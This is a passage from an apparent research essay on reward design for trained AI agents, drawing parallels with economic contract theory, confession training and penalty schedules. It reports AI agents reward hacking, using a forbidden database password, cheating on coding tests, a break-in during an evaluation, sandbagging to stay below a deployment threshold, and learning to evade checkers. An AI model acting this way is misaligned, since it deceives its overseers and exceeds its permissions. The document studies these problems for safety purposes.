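|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With revised penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used only the preference reward, that reward kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The researchers also tried to repair the reward itself by retraining the preference model on about 15,000 examples of the exploits. The retrained model was just as vulnerable, mostly to different exploits, which supports revising penalties throughout training.

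These patterns are forms of counterfeit success, not overreach, and a few hundred replies that start with "Okay" do little harm. Dynalize can act only after a behaviour has appeared in several responses, so the developer would need to run this training in a sandbox if the agent can delete files or break into other systems. Dropping unused penalties is also less suitable for rare but serious violations, because one step without an example doesn't mean that the agent has unlearned the behaviour.

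### Violations that the checker misses

Penalties can be applied only to behaviour that is detected, and they may teach an agent to hide its overreach. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) supports this worry, reporting that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. But without penalties, the outcome reward would strengthen overreach whether or not anyone detects it. Some evidence also suggests that penalties teach more than how to pass a particular check. Shen took models trained only on tasks with resource limits and tested them on 32 new tasks in which the rules for evidence changed partway through. The model trained with penalties finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone, and both models completed all the work.

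Transfer was weaker in Yu's experiment. Training a model only on banking and travel tasks reduced its violations on office tasks from 34.8% to 16.7%, and most of the reduction involved tools that also appeared in training. Neither experiment tested whether the agents behaved differently when they had reason to think no one was checking.

Yu keeps the checker running after training to block forbidden actions before they take effect. It intervened in 8.8% of the trained model's attempts, down from 39.2% before training. A developer can also keep some checks out of the reward and use them only for testing. If violations decrease only on the checks used in training, the agent has probably learned to evade those checks rather than to avoid overreach.

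## When should a failure or an admission go unpunished?

A failure should go unpunished if the attempt stayed within the agent's permissions, did no lasting harm and could have shown the agent something useful. An admission should go unpunished because an agent that loses reward by admitting misconduct learns to hide it. The developer can still penalise overreach under both rules.

### A contract that tolerates early failure

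The economics paper *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how an employer can get a worker to try new methods. The worker has two rounds, each of which ends in success or failure. In each round, the worker can use a conventional method, try a new one or shirk. The employer sees only the results and can't set a negative wage.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. The conventional method succeeds half the time. A new method succeeds 40% of the time on the first try, but 90% of the time on the second if the first succeeded. An agent that explores tries the new method first and returns to the conventional one if it fails. It averages 1.06 successes (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), compared with 1.00 for using the conventional method twice.

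The agent may still avoid exploring if the new method takes more effort. Let a round of the conventional method cost the agent 3 and a round of the new one 4, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds 20% of the time. If every success pays 10, the agent keeps 4 on average after costs by using the conventional method twice, and only 3.2 by exploring. Under Manso's formulas, the cheapest contract that makes this agent explore pays:

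- nothing for a success in the first round
- 10 for a success that follows a failure
- about 20.8 for two successes in a row

Exploring now leaves the agent with 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for using the conventional method twice. The contract pays nothing for an early success because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, since exploring produces them 36% of the time and the conventional method 25%. An agent that fails and then succeeds earns 10, while one that succeeds and then fails earns nothing.

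The best contract can even pay for a first-round failure. It does so only when the new method is so likely to fail at first that a failure is better evidence of exploration than two successes are, and the conventional method is much easier for the agent. Such a payment also tempts the agent to shirk, so the contract has to add a large reward for two successes.

Manso also considers the threat of firing the agent after an early failure. This discourages shirking, but it can push the agent back to the conventional method. The principal also has to commit to the later rewards in advance, because contracts that cover one round at a time make exploration more expensive or fail to produce it.

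### Five ways to pay for lemonade

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the price and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a good strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. Selling at the school was the most profitable strategy, but it required a very different product. Participants who moved there without changing the recipe and price would do worse at first.

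The researchers randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. Profits were in francs, an experimental currency worth one US cent each.

| Pay scheme | People | Found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period, whatever the profit | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
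| The same threat, with a payment of 250 francs if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

People whose first ten periods didn't count toward their pay spent 82% of those periods away from the business district, compared with 51% for people paid a share of profits from the start. Higher pay can't explain this, because they received the same share of profits for half as many periods. Freedom to fail wasn't enough by itself. Failure didn't reduce the pay of people on a fixed wage either, but only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would later earn a share of profits.

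Participants could reach the 800-franc threshold without exploring, so the threat of an early end made the old strategy safer. The 250-franc payment made failure partly tolerable again, and more people found the school.

### What carries over to a trained agent

Part of this argument depends on human effort and attitudes to risk. In Manso's model, if neither method takes effort, the agent and the principal want the same thing and no special contract is needed. Effort doesn't matter to a trained agent unless the reward includes a penalty for it, such as a deduction for each step. Without that penalty, a plain reward for every success would make exploring the better choice in the example above. Ederer and Manso also found that risk-averse people did worse when their pay depended on profits from the start, but this need not apply to an agent trained to maximise its average reward.

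The value of information applies to learned agents too, so the developer should score the whole period over which the agent can use what it learns. Scoring each round separately favours the conventional method, by 0.5 to 0.4, whereas scoring both rounds together favours exploring, by 1.06 to 1.00.

An outcome reward at the end of an episode already leaves failed attempts unpunished. An agent repairing an invoice program can run nine failed experiments on a copy of the program and still earn a reward of 1 if the tenth works. A rule that subtracts reward for each failed experiment, or ends the episode after the first one, would favour familiar edits. A ratchet reward for early progress could have the same effect. But an outcome reward gives no credit for information that helps only in a later episode.

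In the model, a failure is also no worse than a missing success. If a failed experiment can wipe the company's files, leaving it unpunished encourages the same gamble as a reward floor. The case for tolerance is strongest in a sandbox, where a failure wastes only time.

### Credit for stopping on a broken task

An agent given an impossible task needs an alternative to trying ever riskier methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the July break-in. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part, but a reward based only on outcomes would have scored their refusal no higher than any other failure.

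OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI has described this as a plan and has not published training results.

Research on models' internal activity gives some indirect support for offering agents an exit. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find a signal inside three language models that tracks how badly a task is going. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the signal rose over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less. Weakening it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing, so suppressing the signal is not a safe substitute for an exit. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the signal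 distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. The signal may help show when an agent needs an exit, but the study didn't test whether rewarding agents for taking one reduces cheating.

The size of the credit matters. Suppose overreach succeeds 60% of the time on an impossible task and carries an expected penalty of 0.5. It then earns 0.1 on average, so the credit for stopping must exceed 0.1. If the agent can also stop on solvable tasks, where an honest attempt succeeds 50% of the time, the credit must stay below 0.5 or the agent will stop there too. In general:

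overreach success rate − expected penalty < credit for stopping < honest success rate

The table shows which credits meet both conditions when overreach succeeds 60% of the time.

| Expected penalty for overreach | Solvable tasks succeed 50% of the time | Solvable tasks succeed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No credit works | No credit works |
| 0.2 | Between 0.4 and 0.5 | No credit works |
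| 0.5 | Between 0.1 and 0.5 | Between 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.6 | Between 0 and 0.5 | Between 0 and 0.2 |

Credit for stopping works best alongside a penalty for overreach. Without the penalty, a credit large enough to compete with the reward for overreach would also make the agent abandon tasks it could solve.

If a grader can identify broken tasks, it can do better by giving credit for stopping only on those tasks. Suppose the credit is 0.4 and the agent isn't sure whether its task is broken. If every stop earns the credit, stopping beats an honest attempt once the agent estimates more than a 20% chance that the task is broken. If only correct stops earn it, that threshold rises to 56%. Overreach worth 0.1 is never the best choice in either case.

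Developers often don't know which tasks are broken, as with the 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's evaluation. A developer could break some training tasks on purpose, for example by removing a file the agent needs, and mix them with tasks that have a known solution. An agent trained this way might still learn to recognise deliberate faults but miss accidental ones.

The training method can also make a small credit for stopping too strong. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 5% of the time and stopping earns 0.04, so attempting is slightly better on average. In a group of seven attempts and one stop, all seven attempts fail 70% of the time. When they do, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the stop an advantage of +2.65 however small the credit is. Training would then strengthen stopping on a task that the agent should attempt.

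### Confessions

Stopping safely requires the agent to recognise a problem before it oversteps. OpenAI has also tried to obtain an honest account afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method with four steps:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and the answer receives its ordinary reward.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession, a separate report on that answer.
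3. The model lists the instructions and objectives it should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A second model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the confession and never changes the reward for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. A model that cheated keeps any reward the cheating earned and gains more by admitting it.

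Proponents of confession rewards argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn them, even when the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking its grader, so cheating earns more than honest work. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The model can make that likely by pointing to the code that tricked the tests, because checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

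### How well confessions work

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, false claims and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess was higher. For example, if it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations.

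In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, regardless of how many words the sentence had. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the model came to admit nearly every failure. This supports the argument that an honest report can be easier to learn than a second deception, at least when the fault is simple to describe and check.

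Most missed confessions came from confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent therefore can't confess to overreach that it doesn't recognise.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report breaking a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. This makes the reports more useful, but it could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty.

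Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The prompt warned that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid scoring above 50%.

The method also depends on what the model is asked to report. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer the developer's questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model could also admit a minor fault and omit a serious one, which the judge would notice only by checking the whole answer. The results were mixed when the researchers gave monitors the confession in addition to the model's written reasoning or in place of it. In many cases, a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning, though some of these tests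 measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than misconduct.

Rewarding the answer and the confession separately doesn't fully separate the two behaviours, because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change the main model. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) train agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave.

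### Does a free admission remove deterrence?

A developer can leave an admission unpunished and still penalise overreach that other evidence reveals. The agent would have less reason to behave if confessing cancelled the penalty for overreach.

Suppose the repair agent succeeds 50% of the time by permitted means and 90% of the time with the database password. A checker detects use of the password 20% of the time and subtracts 3 from the reward, an average penalty of 0.6. An accurate report earns 1, and a false denial earns 0.5 on average because the judge accepts it half the time. The table shows the sum of the average rewards for the work and the report.

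| Effect of an admission | Permitted work, accurate report | Overreach, then admission | Overreach, then denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the penalty | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Triggers the penalty | 1.5 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cancels the penalty | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

If an admission has no effect on the penalty, an agent earns the most reward by doing permitted work, and one that has overreached still does better by admitting it. If an admission triggers the penalty, an agent that has overreached does better by denying it. If an admission cancels the penalty, the best strategy is to overreach and then admit it.

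The table adds the two rewards to keep the comparison simple, but OpenAI has good reason to train on them separately, because misconduct can be easier to prove than compliance. If the judge accepted 95% of honest admissions but only 80% of honest claims of compliance, a combined reward would give overreach an extra 0.15.

OpenAI also points out that a developer who knows for certain that a model broke a rule can penalise the violation directly. Confessions are for cases where the developer doesn't know. The agent faced no penalty in those cases anyway, so leaving an admission unpunished neither weakens nor strengthens deterrence. In the weak-judge experiment, the model kept cheating while it confessed.

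Confessions can still help reduce overreach later. If several agents admit to using the same password, the developer can remove the password, repair the task or write a check that detects its use. The new check should cover every attempt, including those in which the agent denied using the password. An agent then loses reward for using the password, not for reporting it.

Penalising a model based on its self-reports can also hurt honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating on programming tasks, one based on self-reports and the other on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. In one set of longer runs, the self-report penalty eventually subtracted an average of 0.75 from the reward for honest solutions that passed, compared with 0.01 for the detector penalty. Cheating was rare under both penalties, at 0.8% and 1.0%. The model produced fewer honest solutions under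 the self-report penalty (16.8% against 21.5%), but with only seven pairs of runs, that difference could be due to chance.

### Tolerating failure, admission and overreach

Suppose the repair agent tries an unusual edit on a copy of the program and breaks all ten tests. It then uses the database password to make the tests pass, and reports both actions. The developer should treat the failed edit, the use of the password and the report separately.

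The failed edit needs no penalty, because it did no damage and might have led to a repair. The agent's report should earn full credit for accuracy, even though it reveals misconduct. The agent should lose reward for using the password if the checker detects this independently, and the report should not change that penalty.

An agent that isn't punished for the failed edit still has a reason to find one that works, because the failed edit earns no reward. But using the password lets the agent succeed, so leaving that unpunished makes the agent more likely to do it again. A developer who is happy for the agent to use the database should say so in the instructions.

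## How does a trained reward differ from pay under a contract?

A contract offers payment to an agent that already has its own aims, and the agent decides whether the payment is worth the work. A training reward instead changes the agent itself. Findings about pay therefore apply to training when they depend only on how much better one result scores than another, but they often fail when they depend on the effort the work takes, the agent's freedom to refuse or its plans for later pay.

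### Paying for effort that the principal can't see

Suppose the company with the faulty invoices hires a human programmer. She can study the code carefully or make a quick guess. Careful work raises the chance of a successful repair from 40% to 80%, but it takes effort that she counts as equal to losing 1 unit of pay. The company can see whether the repair works but not how carefully she worked. Economists call this a hidden-action problem. The company states its terms first, and she accepts or refuses them. If she accepts, she chooses how carefully to work and receives the pay the terms set for the result.

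*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) lists the conditions that such a contract usually has to meet. The agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting as by refusing, and the action the principal wants must be the agent's best choice under the terms. Limited liability also requires that no payment be negative.

If the company can't fine the programmer, it pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure. A bonus of b gives her 0.8b − 1 on average for careful work and 0.4b for a guess, so careful work is at least as good for her when b is at least 2.5. At 2.5, careful work earns her 2 on average and costs her 1, so she has a surplus of 1. If the company can fine her, it can pay 1.5 for success and charge 1 for failure. Careful work then earns her 1 on average, which only covers its cost, so she has no surplus. A guess also leaves her with zero,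 and economists usually assume that an agent who is indifferent between two options chooses the one the principal prefers.

Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, derive the cheapest payments for an agent that chooses between low and high effort. Let effort cost c and raise the chance of success from α to β. For an agent that cares only about its average pay and receives it without delay, their formulas become:

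- with fines: (1 − α)c/(β − α) for success and −αc/(β − α) for failure
- without fines: c/(β − α) for success and 0 for failure

The table applies them to three jobs in which careful work costs 1.

| Success with a guess | Success with care | Success / failure pay, with fines | Success / failure pay, no fines | Surplus, no fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 2.5 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 1.5 / −1 | 2.5 / 0 | 1 |
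| 60% | 80% | 2 / −3 | 5 / 0 | 3 |

In each row, the gap between pay for success and pay for failure is the same with and without fines. That gap makes careful work worthwhile. The fine only moves money from the programmer back to the company.

Limited liability can still prevent useful work. If a repair is worth 4 to the company, careful work adds 1.6 to its average value and costs 1. The company keeps 2.2 on average after paying her if it can use fines, but only 1.2 if it can't, less than the 1.6 it would get by paying nothing and letting her guess.

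If the agent can pay, the principal has an easy solution, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* as selling the project to the agent. The programmer would pay the company 2.2 in advance and keep the full 4 if the repair worked, so she would bear the project's full gain or loss. This requires an agent that has the money and doesn't mind the risk. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) rule out negative payments because allowing them would make the principal's problem trivial. Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, add that contracts requiring the agent to pay are generally impractical.

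### What a developer can do that an employer can't

A developer can set a training reward to any number, and a reward of 1,000 costs no more than a reward of 1. The programmer's surplus therefore has no counterpart in training. The choice between paying +1.5/−1 and +2.5/0 matters a great deal to the company, because the second contract costs twice as much on average. As training rewards, the two schedules differ only by a constant, so GRPO gives each attempt the same advantage under either schedule.

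The size of the bonus also matters less. The programmer needs a bonus of 2.5 because careful work takes her more effort. A trained agent's reward normally includes no penalty for effort, so any positive reward for success favours the approach that succeeds more often.

A trained agent cannot refuse, either. Yılmaz and colleagues represent refusal as an extra action with zero cost and zero payment. An honest report also scores zero under the +1/0 schedule, but the agent is not guaranteed that score. The programmer can always get zero by leaving, whereas the developer can score the agent's report −1 and start the next episode anyway. Even if an agent learns to do nothing under heavy penalties, which may look like quitting, the developer can still change the reward and keep training it.

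A contract also influences an agent through the pay it expects. Yılmaz and colleagues simulated an agent with a mistaken picture of how its actions affect the world, and a principal with a correct one. Averaged over 20 randomly generated problems, the principal promised this agent more than it would have promised a well-informed one but paid it less. The agent had overestimated how often it would be paid. In training, however, the update depends on the reward each attempt actually received. A developer can apply a new scoring rule to attempts the agent has already made without telling the agent.

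### Why training rewards have floors

Limited liability doesn't explain why so many training rewards have a floor, since a trained agent can't go bankrupt. Often the floor exists because the checker only measures whether the task succeeded. If a repair fails a set of ten tests, the result is the same even if the agent also wiped the company's files. In other cases the developer keeps penalties small on purpose, because large ones can teach an agent to abstain or do nothing.

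A floor can also protect the rest of the training signal. Suppose two of eight attempts at a repair succeed and score 1, five fail harmlessly and score 0, and one destroys the files and scores −100. Dividing by the standard deviation gives:

| Attempt | Advantage, disaster scored −100 | Advantage, disaster scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.40 | +1.46 |
| Harmless failure | +0.37 | −0.21 |
| Disaster | −2.65 | −1.88 |

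When the disaster scores −100, training strengthens harmless failures almost as much as successes. Raising that score to −1 restores the difference between failures and successes, but it discourages the disaster less. Like any floor on the score, it also gives the agent an incentive to gamble again, so a developer who needs the floor for stability may do better to block the destructive action.

The remedy for a floor on reward also differs. An employer can make the agent bear losses only up to what the agent can pay, while a developer has to find a way to measure the losses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare selling the project to an agent with giving an AI system the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. The AI system's reward can be negative, but nobody knows how to write down that function.

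### After the last update

Once training ends, a score affects the model only if the developer uses it to train the model again. A programmer has less reason to work carefully if the company cancels her bonus, but a trained model with fixed parameters keeps the behaviour it learned even if the developer edits the old reward schedule. A model that learned to gamble under a reward floor may therefore keep gambling in deployment, when it receives no reward for winning and its principal bears every loss.

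The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so reward could have influenced the agents only through their earlier training, including whatever it had taught them about scorers.

### Stock options

Stephen Ross showed in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that no pay schedule makes every person who maximises expected utility more willing to take risks. Expected utility is the average personal value of the possible results, and an extra dollar usually has less value to someone who already has many. Ross's result applies to stock options, which pay the amount by which a share's price exceeds a fixed level, and nothing if the price is lower. That floor does not always make executives take more risk, though people often assume it does.

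Besides changing the executive's worst result, an option can make her richer or poorer and magnify the effect of share price changes on her wealth. Suppose the share price is 150, and a risky project would move it to 110 or 220 with equal chances. The executive has no wealth besides her share or option, and she judges gains and losses in proportion to her wealth, so halving it and doubling it cancel out. If she owns one share, the project multiplies her wealth by 0.73 or 1.47. The product of these is above 1, so she accepts the project.

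If she instead holds an option that pays the excess over 100, it is worth 50 today, counting only what it would pay at the current price. The project would turn that into 10 or 120, multiplying her wealth by 0.2 or 2.4. The product is only 0.48, so she refuses. The option's floor has no effect because the share price stays above 100 in both cases. She changes her mind because the same fall in the share price now takes most of her wealth.

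An agent that maximises average reward would accept the project under either arrangement, since the average payoff rises from 150 to 165 with the share and from 50 to 65 with the option. Reward doesn't lose value for such an agent as it accumulates, so the agent lacks the risk aversion that can outweigh an option's floor for a person, unless the learning rule or the danger of ending an episode early produces something similar. In this respect, the folk theory of options fits trained agents better than it fits executives.

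### High-water marks

A high-water mark, which pays a fund manager only for gains above the fund's previous peak, resembles a best-so-far reward, but how closely depends on how long the manager expects to stay. Suppose a fund is at its peak and the manager receives 20% of any further gain. Each year, she can either take a sure gain of 5 or toss a coin to gain or lose 20. The table shows her average total fee under two plans.

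| Years left | Sure gain every year | Coin first, then sure gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

A loss in the manager's last year costs her only the fee she might have earned. But if she has ten years left, a loss of 20 means she works for four years without a fee before she is back at the peak. The mark then makes her bear her full share of the loss, because she earns no fee on the later gains that recover it.

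Panageas and Westerfield (2009) found in *High-Water Marks* that a manager with no fixed end date, even one with no aversion to risk, keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets and the rest in a riskless one instead of betting as heavily as possible. They conclude that convex pay, in which gains count for more than losses, leads to risk-seeking only when the horizon is finite. *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* (2014) describes an exception in which binding limits on the manager's risk-taking can make walking away her best choice.

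A training episode usually has the finite horizon that makes convex pay dangerous. When the Fiatlux robot falls, its next episode starts with a fresh record, so it can earn reward again without first getting back to its old peak. A fund manager would be in a similar position if he could close a failed fund and open a new one each day. A developer could bring the robot's situation closer to the long-serving manager's by continuing the episode after a fall and keeping the old record, because the robot would then earn nothing while it was getting back to its old peak.

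### Clawbacks and delayed pay

A clawback lets an employer recover pay after learning that the results were worse than they seemed or that the employee broke the rules. It deters misconduct because employees know they could lose the pay. Training has an equivalent as long as the developer corrects the score before the update. For example, a reward function can take back credit for progress that the agent loses later in the same episode, so the agent trains only on the corrected rewards.

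Once a reward has updated the model, the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI discovered that it had rewarded an agent for copying a library the agent was supposed to recreate, but by then the reward had already changed the model's parameters. A developer can return to an earlier version of the model or train against the behaviour, but Shen found that a penalty introduced after a model had learned to overreach only partly reduced violations.

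Employers also delay pay until bad results have had time to appear. Collina and colleagues study a version of this with a college endowment that hires fund managers. Each manager has a tab, which records a share of the gains or losses relative to an index fund. The endowment pays the balance at the end, or forgives it if it is negative. With a share of 10%, a manager who beats the index by 30 one year and trails it by 20 the next receives 1 in total. Annual bonuses with no deductions for losses would have paid 3.

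Forgiveness could still encourage a manager with a negative tab to gamble. Collina and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small if the endowment chooses managers with a suitable learning algorithm. Such an algorithm doesn't keep hiring a manager who does worse than the index fund, so the final balance can't fall far below zero. In training, the developer can normally see the whole episode before scoring it. A developer who gives zero for every backward step, as with the underwater vehicle, therefore gives up a deduction that would have been easy to make.

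Delaying people's pay can weaken it as an incentive. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment with commercial bank loan officers. Pay that depended strongly on results led the officers to screen applications more thoroughly and make more profitable lending decisions. Deferring the pay weakened this effect, and so did limited liability. Personality traits affected how the officers behaved, but the researchers found no sign that these traits changed the response to the incentives.

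The result for limited liability shows that protection from losses can reduce care as well as encourage gambling. A trained agent could show the same pattern if checking its work took extra steps and the developer subtracted reward for each step. The result for deferred pay applies less well to trained agents. A trained agent prefers earlier rewards only if the developer discounts later ones, although a long delay makes it harder to determine during training which action led to the reward.

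### When success raises the target

In economics, the "ratchet effect" is almost the opposite of a ratchet reward. The target rises after a success, so the same performance earns less next time, and the agent has a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980) writes in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that using current performance to set future targets is an almost universal feature of economic planning.

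Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above its target, and the planner raises the next target by half of any excess. The factory expects to exceed its target in each of its five remaining years. One extra unit this year earns 1 now but raises the next four targets by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, reducing later bonuses by 0.94 in total. If the unit takes 0.2 of effort to make, the factory is better off not making it. In the last year, making the same unit would leave the factory 0.8 better off.

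The planner could avoid this by promising not to raise the target. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) assumes that the planner can't commit to any procedure for revising the scheme, so firms underproduce to avoid harder terms. In a two-period model by Tirole and Laffont (1988), the agent knows its own ability, but the principal must infer it from the first period's results. The principal then offers new terms, and the agent can accept them or quit.

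Targets rise in training too. As the repair agent improves, its group's average score rises, and an attempt that once had a positive advantage may have a negative one. The agent still doesn't learn to hold back, because an attempt that deliberately passes fewer tests scores below the others in its group and becomes less likely. The update gives it no credit for keeping later averages low.

The effect can appear if the target rises within the period the reward covers. Suppose a developer gives the agent two repair jobs in one episode and rewards only the improvement from the first to the second, at 0.1 for each additional test passed. An agent that passes two tests and then ten earns 0.8, while an agent that passes ten both times earns nothing. Training would teach the agent to do badly on the first job. The developer can prevent this by also rewarding the first job at the same rate, so that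 the total depends only on the second result, or by scoring the two jobs independently.

A model might also deliberately underperform because it expects its developers to react to its performance, as in OpenAI's sandbagging test. In that test, however, the motive comes from a warning in the prompt, not from the training algorithm's baseline.

### What a contract leaves unsaid

Employers rarely write down every duty, because they can't foresee every situation and long contracts are expensive to draft and enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. A designer may fail to anticipate a side effect, decide that a fuller reward isn't worth the engineering effort, or want something that no known method can turn into a reward. The designer may also release an imperfect reward and plan to revise it later, as parties to a contract may plan to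 renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same written contract walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Law and custom add these unwritten terms to her contract.

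A programmer who earns a bonus of 1 for a repair and nothing for a failure has more to lose than an agent trained on the same +1/0 schedule. If she uses another department's password, her employer can dismiss her, and she may face a lawsuit or prosecution. Limited liability limits only what she can lose in pay. The trained agent has no incentives beyond the schedule, so a bonus plan that is safe to use with an employee may be dangerous as a training reward.

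Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need to consult outside norms, as the worker does. They don't propose a fixed list of values, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies. They wrote before the current generation of language models, which learn a lot about such norms from human text. But a model that knows a norm can still break it if breaking it earns more reward, as Khursheed and colleagues found with models trained on written principles.

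The same paper draws on research about jobs with several parts. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the reward for considerate driving is unreliable. In training, this means lowering the speed reward relative to the reward for considerate driving, which then has more influence. Halving the whole reward changes nothing in standard GRPO.

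A fixed salary does not work as a training reward. A salaried teacher still teaches because she has professional pride and a job to keep, but an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does receives no training signal, so it keeps the habits it had before.

### Contracts for agents that already have rewards

The economic model fits AI more closely when the principal doesn't control the agent's training. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) consider agents owned by different organisations in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They object that adjusting every agent's reward directly assumes "unrealistic freedom of intervention". In their model, the principal instead offers payments on top of the agents' existing rewards. The principal sees only the outcomes and can't make negative payments.

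One of their examples uses the same arithmetic as the programmer's bonus. An action that costs the agent 0.8 produces the outcome the principal wants 90% of the time, while a free action produces it 10% of the time. For a single decision, the smallest payment that makes the costly action worthwhile is 0.8/(0.9 − 0.1), or 1, which leaves the agent an average surplus of 0.1.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested their method on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. Each agent gets five times as much reward for a coin of its own colour as for one of the other colour. The two agents earn the most together if each leaves the other's coins alone, but each has an incentive to take them. The principal learned which actions to subsidise while it had access to the agents' learning problem. The researchers then tested its contracts on agents that it couldn't inspect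 or control. The contracts remained effective, and a simpler, hand-written payment rule with the same total subsidy produced a significantly lower combined reward.

These agents respond to the terms of a contract, and could in principle hold out for more, because of how their owners trained them. Each agent's policy takes the offered contract as an input and was trained to maximise the agent's own reward plus the payment. The same offer would not affect an agent whose training had never made its choices depend on payments.

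## Do trained models treat reward as pay?

Some trained models partly treat reward as pay. Their behaviour changes with what they believe a grader (the process, usually automated, that scores their output) will reward, as an employee's might change with a new bonus plan. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because it can also produce habits that persist when the agent expects no reward. The most direct evidence comes from unfinished versions of one OpenAI model, which became more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader as training went on.

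### Why reward need not become a goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. In his account, training strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. If those computations were about the task, the agent becomes more inclined to do the task. Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if the agent already had them and they helped produce the action.

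Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, and it could then press the button itself. But training has strengthened its tendency to find and collect rubbish, not to seek button presses. It even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of collecting rubbish.

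Selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, contrary to a common counterargument. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Selection for reward also favours seeking anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward.

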